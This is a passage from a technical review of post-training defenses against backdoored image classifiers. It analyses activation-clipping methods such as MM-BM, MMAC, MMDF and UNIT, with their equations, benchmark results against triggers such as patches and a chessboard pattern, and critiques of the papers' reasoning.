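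$$L(Z,\lambda)=\frac{1}{|D|\,|\mathcal Y|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{c\in\mathcal Y}\big[\bar f_c(x;Z)-f_c(x)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_{l}\|z_l\|_2,$$

where $\mathcal Y$ is the set of classes. The first term measures how far clipping has moved the logits of clean images from their original values, and the second measures the size of the bounds. (The first version of the paper has a minus sign before the first term, which would reward moving the logits. The later version corrects it.) An ordinary training loss would reward a higher and higher logit for the true class, and with so few images the bounds could overfit. Matching the old logits gives no such reward, and it also gives the optimizer one target for every class of every image, which is more information than a label provides.

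The neuron from the first section's example shows what $\lambda$ does. Suppose there is one clean image and one logit, and the neuron has an activation of 2.2 and a weight of 0.8. A bound $z$ below 2.2 makes the logit too low by $0.8\,(2.2-z)$, so the quantity to minimize is

$$0.64\,(2.2-z)^2+\lambda z,$$

which is smallest at $z=2.2-\lambda/1.28$ for moderate values of $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$ the bound settles at 2.12, just below the clean activation. With $\lambda=1$ it settles at 1.42 and distorts the clean logit noticeably. A neuron that stays at zero on every clean image has no first term at all, so its bound can sink almost to zero. The quiet neurons that Liu and colleagues wanted to prune thus lose their effect without anyone having to find them.

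Since nobody knows the right $\lambda$ in advance, the algorithm adjusts it as it goes:

1. Start with every bound far above normal activations, for example at 100, so that nothing is clipped, and with $\lambda$ at about 0.1.
2. Change the bounds by one step of gradient descent on $L$.
3. Measure the clipped network's accuracy on the clean set. If it is at least $\pi$, multiply $\lambda$ by a factor $\alpha>1$, which presses harder on the bounds, and keep the current bounds if they are the smallest acceptable ones so far.
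4. If accuracy is below $\pi$, divide $\lambda$ by $\alpha$, which lets the bounds rise again, and return to step 2.

Step 3 of the published pseudocode contains an error. It compares the best bounds so far with the starting bounds, so taken literally, it would keep the first acceptable set and never replace it. Wang and colleagues must have meant to compare the best bounds with the current ones. They found that a wide range of $\alpha$ values works and that a larger $\alpha$ makes the method finish sooner, but a very large one can make the repair worse.

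### One bound per feature map, in three layers

In a convolutional layer, MM-BM gives each feature map one bound. Wang and colleagues clipped only some of the network's layers. For CIFAR-10, they clipped the 1st, 5th and 9th convolutional layers of a ResNet-18, all fairly near the input, a choice they describe as arbitrary. For CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of the dataset, and for German traffic signs, they clipped the first three convolutional layers for efficiency.

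These choices keep the learning problem small. In a standard-width ResNet-18, the three layers have 64, 64 and 128 filters, so there are 256 bounds to learn, while fine-tuning the same network adjusts about 11 million weights. This helps explain why MM-BM can work with 20 clean images per class and loses less accuracy than a method that retrains the weights on a small sample.

Most of the network, however, has no bounds. If a trigger causes only small changes in the early layers but large ones later, clipping in these three layers may miss it.

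### Local triggers fall, the chessboard stays

The main test used CIFAR-10 and the same five triggers as the detection experiments. Four are local: the BadNet patch, a single-color patch, the blended patch and the single brightened pixel. The fifth, the chessboard, covers the whole image.

Wang and colleagues compared MM-BM with three repairs that retrain the network. Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the network to ignore it. For this comparison, they gave the method the true target class, which a real defender would not know. Fine-Pruning prunes the network and then fine-tunes it. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images and then trains the original to match the copy's activations.

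The table shows the average ASR in percent, and the column headings give the number of clean images per class. The last row shows clean accuracy averaged over the ten attacks.

| Trigger and source classes | No defense | Neural Cleanse (500) | Fine-Pruning (500) | NAD (250) | MM-BM (20) | MM-BM, then Fine-Pruning (500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard, one | 99.9 | 39.5 | 31.9 | 3.2 | 99.4 | 55.2 |
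| Chessboard, nine | 99.9 | 38.5 | 52.4 | 3.0 | 99.5 | 53.1 |
| Single pixel, one | 91.1 | 26.9 | 61.1 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.4 |
| Single pixel, nine | 91.3 | 61.2 | 71.6 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| BadNet patch, one | 99.4 | 21.8 | 86.7 | 8.8 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| BadNet patch, nine | 99.9 | 28.3 | 89.5 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| One-color patch, one | 97.8 | 55.9 | 89.2 | 3.9 | 12.2 | 1.2 |
| One-color patch, nine | 98.4 | 93.2 | 86.9 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
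| Blended patch, one | 96.4 | 13.4 | 65.4 | 1.7 | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| Blended patch, nine | 96.9 | 47.5 | 75.5 | 2.1 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| Clean accuracy | 91.4 | 86.1 | 91.2 | 84.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |

With 20 images per class, MM-BM reduced the ASR of the BadNet patch from 99.9% to 1.8% when the attacker used nine source classes. Across all the local triggers, the ASR after MM-BM ranged from 1.8% to 12.2%, and clean accuracy fell by about two points on average. NAD usually achieved a lower ASR on these triggers and was the only method that stopped the chessboard trigger, but it used more than twelve times as many clean images and lost almost seven points of accuracy. MM-BM was the fastest of the four methods, at about 25 seconds per network. With 50 images per class, it reduced the ASR further, most clearly for the one-color patch with a single source class.

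Fine-Pruning did badly on every local trigger, even though it had 500 images per class. Wang and colleagues suggest that no set of neurons in these networks serves only the backdoor. Liu and colleagues had already shown that pruning fails when the backdoor and ordinary images activate the same neurons. Clipping can still work on shared neurons if the trigger drives them above their normal range. The difference between the two methods' results is good evidence that the patch trigger does this.

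On the chessboard trigger, MM-BM did almost nothing. The attack still succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images.

The results in the last column come from MM-BM followed by Fine-Pruning, although one version of the paper labels them as MM-BM alone. Another version of the table and the text of both versions make this clear. The 53% to 55% left for the chessboard therefore doesn't show what clipping alone achieves with 500 images per class. Fine-Pruning by itself left 31.9% and 52.4%, so the table gives no sign that clipping helped against this trigger. It doesn't show that clipping hurt either, because results varied enormously between networks, with standard deviations of around 40 percentage points. The 2023 follow-up gives a better indication of the effect of extra images. Wang and colleagues ran MM-BM alone with 50 images per class and still measured an average of 82%.

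For the local triggers, the combination left no more than 2.4% in any of the eight cases. Some of the improvement over MM-BM alone may come from the larger clean set.

### Other datasets and harder attacks

The results on other datasets followed a similar pattern, although the networks had different designs. Here the attacker always poisoned images from several classes.

| Dataset | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
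|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | BadNet patch | 99.8 | 1.5 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | One-color patch | 97.4 | 16.9 | 66.5 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Single pixel | 95.7 | 13.5 | 65.4 | 61.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | BadNet patch | 97.8 | 1.3 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| Traffic signs | Blended patch | 100.0 | 1.5 | 94.5 | 95.4 |
| Traffic signs | One-color patch | 95.8 | 11.3 | 94.6 | 95.2 |
| Traffic signs | Single pixel | 99.2 | 26.8 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
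| Traffic signs | Chessboard | 99.8 | 78.2 | 94.5 | 94.0 |

The method stopped almost all attacks using the BadNet patch on both datasets where Wang and colleagues tested it, while the chessboard trigger again remained the most effective. The single-pixel trigger fell in between, with more than a quarter of its attacks on traffic signs still succeeding. The method works on more than one dataset and more than one network design, but how well it works depends on the trigger, even among local triggers.

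MM-BM also worked against several more elaborate attacks on CIFAR-10. It reduced the ASR of input-specific triggers from 99% to 12%, of the WaNet warp from 96% to 9%, and of clean-label poisoning from 94% to 2%. Clean accuracy afterward was 86% to 87%, a loss of about three to four points. MM-BM worked equally well whether the attack had one target class or many. In ten networks where every class was the target of some other class, each with its own patch, it left an average ASR of 1.7% and an accuracy of 89.3%. The standard form of MM-BD doesn't work on these networks, because they have no ordinary classes for comparison.

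Like the chessboard trigger, WaNet changes the whole image, but clipping still stopped most of the attack. Spreading a trigger across the image is therefore not enough to defeat clipping.

### Why the chessboard survived

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the chessboard's faintness. It alters each pixel so little that it can change activations only slightly, much less than a patch that replaces the pixels does. They reason that for the attack to succeed anyway, training must teach the network to combine moderate changes in a relatively large number of neurons. The bounds then block very little of the trigger's effect, as in the first section's example of 100 neurons.

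To support this account, they learned two sets of bounds for the same network. They learned the first from clean images, as usual, and the second by running the same procedure on triggered images labeled with the target class. The second set contains roughly the lowest upper bounds that still let the trigger work, so it indicates how strong an activation the backdoor needs in each feature map. They plotted both sets for the first convolutional layer of two networks, one with the BadNet patch and one with the chessboard, each with nine source classes.

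In some feature maps, the patch backdoor needed much higher bounds than clean images did. The clean-image bounds cut off the patch's higher activations, which explains why the attack stopped working. For the chessboard, the two sets of bounds were much closer together, so bounds that let clean images through also let most of the trigger through.

This is a sensible way to examine the failure, and it makes it plausible that the chessboard trigger works without unusually large activations in that layer. The other half of the explanation, that many neurons take part, is still a guess. The two sets of bounds would be similar if a hundred feature maps each contributed a little, but also if a few feature maps with large outgoing weights caused the misclassification while staying within their normal range, or if the trigger acted mainly by lowering activations. Finding out how many feature maps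 matter would take a different experiment, such as restoring the untriggered values in a few of them at a time and checking when the attack fails.

The choice of layer is also a problem. A filter in the first layer computes a weighted sum of a few neighboring pixels. If the chessboard changes each pixel by at most 3, about 1% of the full scale, that sum can't change much, whatever the network has learned. A patch can change the same pixels by up to 255, so much of the contrast in the first layer would appear just because one trigger is bright and the other is faint. Comparing deeper layers, where small changes can add up, would be more informative, but the plots don't cover them. The chessboard might produce large activations there, which bounds on three early layers wouldn't clip.

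MM-BD detected backdoors with this same trigger because the networks gave the target class an abnormally large maximum margin, as the overfitting argument predicts, yet clipping didn't help. The linear model suggests a possible reason. MM-BD can search all valid images, including one that contains the chessboard at full brightness instead of 3 out of 255. In a linear classifier, a pattern 85 times as bright gives a lead 85 times as large, so a minimum of $2\tau$ becomes $170\tau$. The attacker uses only the faint version, so that is the one MM-BM has to stop. Real networks aren't linear, and MM-BD didn't find the chessboard more often than the other triggers, so this can be only part of the reason. It does explain how a network can have a huge maximum margin while its response to the actual trigger stays within ordinary limits.

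The figure compares only two networks, which is enough to show that triggers can differ in this way but not that faint triggers generally spread over many neurons or that bright local ones generally rely on a few. The blended patch, the single pixel and WaNet would have been useful intermediate cases, because clipping reduced all three by different amounts. If the explanation is right, the gap between the two sets of bounds should be smallest for the triggers that clipping handles worst. Wang and colleagues returned to the question in 2023, when they plotted the activations themselves and found a larger increase for the patch than for the chessboard, but they again compared only those two triggers.

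## 2023: Bounds chosen to limit the classifier's confidence

MM-BD detects a backdoor by the target class's large margin, but MM-BM, the repair published with it, only makes the bounds small. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), three of the method's four inventors, find this a little surprising in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*. If an oversized margin is the symptom, the obvious repair is to limit it. Wang and colleagues do this in *Improved Activation Clipping* with Maximum-Margin Activation Clipping (MMAC), which still learns one upper bound per feature map from a few clean images but looks for bounds that limit the clipped network's largest margins.

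### Small bounds and small margins are different goals

A penalty on the size of the bounds ignores how much each neuron influences the answer. Suppose two neurons both reach 1.5 on a clean image. One feeds the target logit with a weight of 0.8 and the other with a weight of 8. As in the earlier sketch of MM-BM, each bound $z$ minimizes the squared change in the clean logit plus a penalty, with $\lambda=1$:

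$$w^2(1.5-z)^2+z.$$

The minimum is at $z=1.5-1/(2w^2)$. MM-BM lowers the weaker neuron's bound to 0.72, which reduces its contribution to the logit by 0.63. It lowers the stronger neuron's bound only to 1.49, which reduces its contribution by 0.06, even though that neuron could do more damage.

If the penalty is instead on the margin, it equals $wz$, because an input that drives a neuron to its bound $z$ adds $wz$ to the target class's margin. The minimum then moves to $z=1.5-1/(2w)$, and each of the two neurons' contributions falls by 0.5.

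Unlike a penalty on individual bounds, the margin also reflects the combined effect of many neurons. In the first section's example, eight neurons together flipped the label even though each was clipped. An input that drives all eight to their bounds has a large margin, so MMAC would lower the bounds. This gave some reason to hope that MMAC would handle the chessboard trigger, which MM-BM had missed.

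### Searching and clipping in turn

MMAC minimizes

$$L(Z,\lambda)=\frac{1}{|D|\,|\mathcal Y|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{c\in\mathcal Y}\big[\bar f_c(x;Z)-f_c(x)\big]^2+\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal Y|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal Y}\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big[\bar f_c(x_{jc};Z)-\max_{k\neq c}\bar f_k(x_{jc};Z)\Big].$$

The first term, from MM-BM, keeps the logits of clean images where they were. The second averages the margin over $J$ artificial images $x_{jc}$ for each class $c$, each of which locally maximizes that class's margin. On CIFAR-10 $J$ is 50, so there are 500 such images. Wang and colleagues use many maxima because a single search can get stuck on a low one, and because they want to reduce large margins wherever they occur. The formula treats every class alike, so the defender doesn't need to know the target class, or even whether there is a backdoor.

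The algorithm alternates between finding these images and adjusting the bounds:

1. Set every bound to 1 and $\lambda$ to about 0.1.
2. Run MM-BD's search on the clipped network to find $J$ images with large margins for each class.
3. Hold those images fixed and change the bounds by gradient descent on $L$.
4. After each change, raise or lower $\lambda$ according to clean accuracy, as MM-BM does.
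5. Every few steps, repeat the search, because the old images may no longer have the largest margins under the new bounds.

The repeated search is expensive. MMAC takes about 274 seconds for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 25 seconds for MM-BM.

The bounds also start at 1, whereas MM-BM's started at around 100. The first term raises a bound if it is too low for clean images. Nothing raises the bound of a neuron whose activation never reaches it on clean images, so that bound stays at 1 or less. Wang and colleagues changed the penalty and the starting point together, so their comparison with MM-BM doesn't show how much each change contributed.

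The first term assumes that the backdoor did not change the logits of clean images, which may not always be true. In *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. In a backdoored network, the internal signal for the target class was clearly higher than for the other classes, even when averaged over clean test inputs. If a ReLU network had the same bias, MMAC would preserve it.

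### Comparing the network with its clipped copy

The Maximum-Margin Defense Framework (MMDF) keeps the original network and runs each new image through both it and the MMAC-clipped copy. The simplest test would be to flag an image when the two give different labels. That misses triggered images on which clipping reduces the target class's lead without removing it. MMDF therefore measures how much the lead shrinks. If $c^*$ is the original network's label for image $x$, the statistic is

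$$S(x)=\Big[f_{c^*}(x)-\max_{k\neq c^*}f_k(x)\Big]-\Big[\bar f_{c^*}(x;Z)-\max_{k\neq c^*}\bar f_k(x;Z)\Big].$$

The defender computes $S$ for the clean set, fits a Gaussian to the results and flags a new image when its $p$-value is below 0.005. Under the fitted Gaussian, fewer than one clean image in 200 would show so large a change. An image that passes keeps the original network's label. For a flagged image, the defender can refuse to answer or use the clipped network's highest-scoring class other than $c^*$.

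In the first section's example, clipping failed to repair one kind of image, whose true class has a logit of 10 and leads the target class by only 1.5. The trigger adds 7.2 to the target logit without clipping and 1.76 with it, so the target class leads by 5.7 in the original network and by 0.26 in the clipped one. Both networks give the attacker's label, but $S$ is 5.44. If $S$ has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on clean images, the threshold is about 1.5, so MMDF flags the image, rules out the attacker's label, and returns the runner-up, which is the true class.

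MMDF cannot help with the other example, where 100 neurons each rise by 0.06 and stay below their bounds. Clipping changes neither margin, so $S$ is zero.

### A low attack rate and a lower repair rate

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues tested six attacks, each using all nine classes other than the target as source classes. The table gives the ASR and then the PACC, in percent, with the number of clean images per class in the headings. The last row gives clean accuracy for networks without a backdoor. I-BAU, the strongest retraining method in the comparison, finds a small change to each image that makes the network misclassify it, then retrains the network to ignore these changes.

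| Trigger | No defense | I-BAU (100) | MM-BM (50) | MMAC (50) | MMDF (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 99.3 / 0.6 | 3.2 / 84.6 | 81.8 / 14.2 | 26.2 / 52.1 | 0.5 / 67.4 |
| BadNet patch | 99.4 / 0.6 | 2.5 / 85.5 | 1.5 / 86.5 | 2.2 / 83.6 | 0.1 / 86.0 |
| Blended patch | 95.1 / 4.7 | 6.6 / 82.5 | 3.5 / 86.9 | 4.0 / 85.2 | 1.2 / 86.9 |
| WaNet | 96.3 / 3.5 | 4.6 / 82.0 | 9.9 / 78.2 | 4.2 / 84.2 | 2.7 / 85.0 |
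| Input-specific | 94.3 / 5.5 | 1.6 / 80.6 | 1.6 / 79.8 | 1.7 / 81.9 | 3.4 / 80.8 |
| Clean-label | 94.1 / 5.7 | 35.6 / 57.0 | 1.8 / 85.8 | 1.7 / 85.8 | 0.0 / 86.8 |
| ACC, no backdoor | 91.4 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 87.5 | 89.0 |

The margin penalty made the biggest difference for the chessboard, where the average ASR fell from 81.8% with MM-BM to 26.2% with MMAC. The standard deviation for MMAC was 36.5 percentage points, close to the maximum of 44 for that average, which would occur if every network had an ASR of either 0% or 100%. MMAC therefore seems to have repaired some networks almost completely and others hardly at all.

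For most other attacks, MMAC did no better than MM-BM, which takes much less computation. MMAC did better against WaNet but slightly worse against the two patches, and it lost another percentage point of accuracy on networks without a backdoor.

MMDF reduced the chessboard's ASR to 0.45%, but this figure mostly measures detection. Once MMDF flags an image, it can't return the original network's label, which is the attacker's target label if the attack succeeded. A defense that flagged every triggered image and then picked one of the nine remaining labels at random would have an ASR of almost zero and a PACC of about 11%.

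MMDF's PACC on the chessboard trigger was 67.4%, meaning that it returned the true label for that share of the triggered images. About 32% received a wrong label other than the attacker's. MMAC had given the true label to 52.1% and the attacker's to 26.2%. If MMDF used the same clipped networks, ruling out the attacker's label recovered the true label for about three-fifths of the images to which MMAC had given the attacker's label, and most of the rest received another wrong label. I-BAU reached a PACC of 84.6% on this trigger with twice as many clean images as MMDF, and Neural Attention Distillation reached 79.9% with four times as many, although both had higher ASRs than MMDF.

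MMDF can flag a triggered image only if clipping changes its output more than it changes a clean image's. MMDF flagged almost all images with the chessboard trigger, so the chessboard must push some activations past MMAC's bounds, although often not far enough for clipping to restore the label. Those activations may still be within their clean range, because MMAC's bounds clip part of that range too, as its loss of clean accuracy shows.

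On input-specific triggers, MMDF did slightly worse than MMAC, with an ASR of 3.4% compared with 1.7%. When MMDF fails to flag an image, it returns the original network's label, even if the clipped network classifies the image correctly. Wang and colleagues compared $S$ for 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images per attack. The two sets of values were clearly separate for the BadNet patch and for clean-label poisoning, which used a similar visible patch, but overlapped for the other four attacks.

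MMDF also raises more false alarms than its threshold suggests. A clean image that passes the test keeps the original label, so only flagged images can change from right to wrong. On networks without a backdoor, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 89.0%, so MMDF must have flagged at least 2.4% of clean images, almost five times the nominal 0.5%. One likely reason is that the defender fits the Gaussian to the same images they used to learn the bounds. MMAC is designed to limit changes in those images' logits, so their margins probably change less than those of new images. Another possible reason is that the version of MMDF Wang and colleagues describe in the overfitting paper also flags any image on which the two networks disagree.

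### Other datasets, fewer source classes

On the other datasets, Wang and colleagues had only five clean images per class and trained five networks for each attack. MMDF almost eliminated the patch attacks. Its ASR was 0% for the BadNet patch on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and German traffic signs, and 0.9% for the blended patch on traffic signs. The chessboard again did better:

| Chessboard attack | MMAC, ASR / PACC | MMDF, ASR / PACC |
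|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 26.6 / 40.3 | 6.9 / 46.7 |
| Traffic signs | 19.1 / 68.2 | 18.0 / 68.8 |
| CIFAR-10, one source class | 58.0 / 30.0 | 4.6 / 63.8 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 2.4 / 85.7 | 10.0 / 79.3 |

On traffic signs, adding the comparison between networks hardly helped. MMDF's ASR there averages 18%, with a standard deviation of 31 points. Four networks at 2.5% and one at 80% would give this average and spread, so a single failure may account for most of the 18%. In such a network, clipping would change the margins of triggered images too little for MMDF to detect them. Both methods also lowered accuracy on traffic signs by more than four points, even without a backdoor.

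Clipping alone (MMAC) worked less well when the attack used one source class instead of nine. The attack success rate was 58.0% for the chessboard pattern and 16.4% for the blended patch, but fell to 2.8% for the BadNet patch. MMDF reduced these rates to 4.6%, 9.2% and 0.4%.

The most surprising result is for the all-to-all attack, in which the trigger makes the network assign each image to the class after its own. MMAC reduced the chessboard's ASR from 89.6% to 2.4% and restored the true label to 85.7% of triggered images. The chessboard is the same faint pattern as before, so if faintness alone had kept its effect under the bounds, clipping should have failed here too. The success of clipping evidently also depends on what the network learns to do with a trigger. In an all-to-all attack, the network has to combine the pattern with evidence about the image's own class, rather than simply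 raise one logit whenever the pattern appears. That may require activations that the bounds disrupt, but Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### When activations can fall below zero

Some networks replace the ReLU with the LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of setting them to zero. Wang and colleagues used 0.1, so a sum of −20 becomes an activation of −2. LeakyReLU activations have no upper or lower limit.

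They trained a ResNet-18 with LeakyReLUs on CIFAR-10 with the BadNet patch and recorded the smallest and largest activation in each feature map of the first convolutional layer. The trigger made the positive values larger and the negative ones more negative. A ceiling alone would leave the negative excursions untouched, so they learned a lower bound $a$ as well as an upper bound $z$:

$$\bar h=\max\big(a,\min(h,z)\big).$$

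With both bounds, MMAC reduced the ASR from almost 100% to 4.8% and clean accuracy from 92.0% to 87.2%, with a PACC of 75.7%. MMDF reached an ASR of 0.01%, a PACC of 78.4% and a clean accuracy of 90.1%. Both PACC figures are about eight percentage points lower than for the same trigger in ReLU networks.

Wang and colleagues tested only one kind of network and one trigger. They did not try the upper bounds alone, so the test doesn't show how much the lower bounds contributed. But because it found that backdoor activations can be large and negative, the premise that backdoors produce large activations has to mean, for a LeakyReLU network, activations far above or below the clean range.

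### An argument from slopes

The overfitting paper includes an appendix on why clipping should stop a trigger. It considers a small pattern $\delta$, which the attacker adds to an image $x_s$ from class $s$ to get the label $t$. If $f_{t-s}=f_t-f_s$ is the target class's lead over the source class, then for a small enough pattern

$$f_{t-s}(x_s+\delta)\approx f_{t-s}(x_s)+\delta\cdot\nabla f_{t-s}(x_s),$$

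where $\nabla$ is the gradient, the slope of the function in every direction. The earlier $2\tau$ result for linear classifiers then applies to the last term, with the gradient in place of the weights.

For the clipped network, Wang and colleagues replace the part of the last term that involves the target logit by the largest value it could have:

$$\bar f_{t-s}(x_s+\delta)\ \lesssim\ \bar f_t(x_s)-\bar f_s(x_s)+\|\delta\|\,\|\nabla\bar f_t(x_s)\|-\delta\cdot\nabla\bar f_s(x_s).$$

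(The published formula has a plus sign before $\bar f_s(x_s)$, which must be a mistake.) They argue that clipping preserves the source logit and its slope on images of class $s$, but may reduce the target logit and flatten its slope, because a neuron that has reached its bound no longer responds to changes in the input. If the reduction is large enough, the right-hand side is negative and the trigger fails.

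The important steps in the argument are hedged with "may", and there are reasons to doubt that these effects explain much. The slope is measured at the clean image, where clipping doesn't change the slope of a neuron that is below its bound, and MMAC tries to choose bounds that clean images rarely need to exceed. In the first section's example, the neuron's activation stays under 2.2 until the trigger drives it to 9. Clipping stops that trigger because the activation crosses the bound on the way, which can't be seen from the slope at the clean image.

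The argument also requires the target logit to fall on clean images of class $s$, but the first term of MMAC's objective keeps all the logits of clean images, including that one, close to their original values. The approximation is also only good for small patterns, so it applies better to the chessboard than to a patch that replaces pixels outright, even though clipping does worst against the chessboard and best against the patch. The experiments are much better evidence for the method than this derivation.

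### Large margins without an attacker

A network can become overconfident in one class without any poisoning. The most direct evidence comes from a test in which Wang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on clean data, with 1,000 images of every class except trucks and increasing numbers of truck images. MM-BD tolerated moderate imbalance but raised false alarms when the imbalance was severe. Because poisoning also adds images to the target class, the researchers checked that imbalance wasn't the real cause of the large margins in backdoored networks. With 4,000 images in every class, including poisoned ones, MM-BD still detected the backdoor, with a $p$-value of $2.7\times10^{-7}$.

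Research on imbalanced data, unrelated to attacks, describes the same effect. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing* (2022) reports that ordinary training gives common classes artificially large weights in the last layer. *Normalizing Batch Normalization for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2025) reports that the logits of common classes have a higher mean and variance than those of rare ones.

Over-training could plausibly inflate margins as well. With two classes, the usual training loss for an image with margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. This loss never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins even after the network classifies every training image correctly, unless something else limits the weights.

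In the overfitting paper, Wang and colleagues tried to correct both problems by clipping. MMAC itself doesn't help, because it preserves the logits of clean images, and in an imbalanced network those are the logits that are wrong. On one imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, it changed accuracy from 73.4% to 72.6%. They therefore replaced its first term with cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct label $y$:

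$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}L_{CE}\big(\bar f(x;Z),y\big)+\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal Y|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal Y}\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big[\bar f_c(x_{jc};Z)-\max_{k\neq c}\bar f_k(x_{jc};Z)\Big].$$

This method is called Maximum-Margin Overfitting Mitigation (MMOM). The weights still don't change, and the clean set contains 50 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 5 per class for CIFAR-100.

They removed images from the training sets so that the largest class was 10 or 100 times the size of the smallest. In the "long tail" version, class sizes shrink steadily from one class to the next. In the "step" version, half the classes are large and half are small. The table shows the test accuracy, in percent, of a 32-layer ResNet on a test set with the same number of images from each class.

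| Imbalance | CIFAR-10, before | After MMOM | CIFAR-100, before | After MMOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tail, 100 to 1 | 73.4 | 81.0 | 40.9 | 41.4 |
| Long tail, 10 to 1 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 59.2 | 59.6 |
| Step, 100 to 1 | 67.9 | 77.4 | 39.2 | 37.1 |
| Step, 10 to 1 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |

MMOM helped most on CIFAR-10 with severe imbalance, where accuracy rose a lot on the rare classes and fell a little on the common ones. It lowered accuracy in one case, CIFAR-100 with a 100-to-1 step imbalance. The network there was trained on only five images of each rare class and rarely recognized those classes, and clipping can't supply features the network never learned. A training method that takes class sizes into account did better than MMOM in every case, but it has to be used from the start. On networks trained with balanced data, MMOM lowered accuracy by no more than 0.23 percentage points.

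To test over-training, they trained a network on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 200. Overall accuracy rose from 73.4% to 75.1%, but accuracy on the two rarest classes fell. MMOM then raised overall accuracy to 82.8%. Because the extra passes improved overall accuracy, the experiment tested longer training on imbalanced data rather than over-training.

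These results show that clipping can correct a bias toward common classes. They are weaker evidence about margins, because Wang and colleagues report accuracy, not margins. On the CIFAR-10 long tail, accuracy was 80.1% with $\lambda=0$, which removes the margin penalty, and 80.8% with the best $\lambda$. So about nine-tenths of the gain came from fitting the bounds to a small balanced set of labeled images. The penalty contributed the rest, and it also shifted accuracy from the most common class to the rarest.

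*Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration* reports that clipping also helps networks that have not been attacked. Capping their feature values makes them less overconfident on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. An improvement after clipping is therefore not evidence that a network had a backdoor.

Large margins can have causes other than a backdoor, which matters more for detection than for repair. Clipping can remove a backdoor if triggers cause large activations, even if other things cause them too. But a defender who wants to infer a backdoor from a large margin has to rule out the other causes, and without the training set they can't check whether one class was more common. Wang and colleagues suggest running MMDF and MMOM side by side when the cause is unknown, but they did not test the combination.

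An attacker can also exploit this confusion. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) poisoned imbalanced sets of handwritten digits by adding a trigger to images from rare classes and relabeling them as the most common class. The same number of poisoned images produced a higher attack success rate as the imbalance grew. The most common class is thus an attractive target, and it is also the class whose large margin a defender could most easily attribute to its size.

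## 2024: A separate bound for every neuron

A backdoor neuron may also help the network classify ordinary images. Cheng, Shen and colleagues designed their 2024 method, *UNIT*, to account for this possibility. It bounds every neuron's activation and tightens each bound separately until accuracy on clean images has fallen by about as much as the defender allows.

### Neurons that serve both purposes

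In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues described backdoor neurons that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs. A defender can delete such neurons without lowering clean accuracy. Cheng and colleagues argue that newer attacks put the backdoor into what they call hybrid neurons, which also process ordinary features. Deleting a hybrid neuron removes part of the backdoor but also lowers clean accuracy.

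Suppose the target class is "truck", and a neuron that feeds the truck logit with a weight of 0.8 has an activation of 2 on real trucks. The trigger raises the activation to 9. Deleting the neuron removes the trigger's effect on it but also lowers the truck logit of every real truck by 1.6, which changes the label of any truck whose lead over the next class was smaller than that. Capping the activation at 2.2 leaves real trucks unaffected and reduces the trigger's contribution from 7.2 to 1.76.

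The cap separates the neuron's two uses only because they produce activations of different sizes. If the trigger raised the activation to 2 instead of 9, a defender who capped the neuron would face the same choice as one who deleted it. The hybrid-neuron argument explains why clipping might work better than pruning, but it depends on the premise that triggers produce large activations.

Cheng and colleagues' evidence for hybrid neurons came from applying a recent pruning method, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), to a network with the reflection trigger. As RNP deleted more neurons, clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) fell together. They concluded that no pruning threshold could remove this backdoor without a substantial loss of accuracy. But the two would also fall together if the backdoor had its own neurons and RNP failed to find them. In 2022 tests on a different network,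 Zheng and colleagues deleted neurons by batch-normalization mismatch and removed most of the reflection backdoor with little loss of accuracy. Their result suggests that the way RNP ranks neurons may partly explain why accuracy and ASR fell together.

Li and colleagues found more direct evidence in their deletion experiments, where some filters in both early and late layers served both purposes. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (Li, Yu and Yi, 2024) reports the same overlap in all four blocks of a ResNet-18. Choosing deletions by a fixed rule was so hard that Li, Yu and Yi trained a program to choose them by trial and error.

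These measurements show that shared filters exist, but not how much of the backdoor depends on them. A filter counts as shared even if deleting it only slightly damages each task, and the effects of deleting several filters don't simply add up. A shared filter may also contain separate weights for the two tasks, as Li and colleagues assume. A cap can't limit the effects of those weights separately, because it acts only on the filter's output.

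### Why one rule for all neurons fell short

The simplest way to set bounds is to apply the same statistical rule to every neuron. Cheng and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 network with the DFST backdoor, whose trigger is a sunny look that a second network adds to the whole picture. They set each bound at

$$z=\mu+Z\,s,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on clean images, and $Z$ (here a single number) is the same for all neurons. Without clipping, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. With $Z=3.5$, the ASR was still about 20% and clean accuracy was 90%. With $Z=1.5$, the ASR fell to 4%, but so did most of the network's usefulness, since accuracy dropped to 40%. UNIT's learned bounds reached the same 4% with an accuracy of 91.6%.

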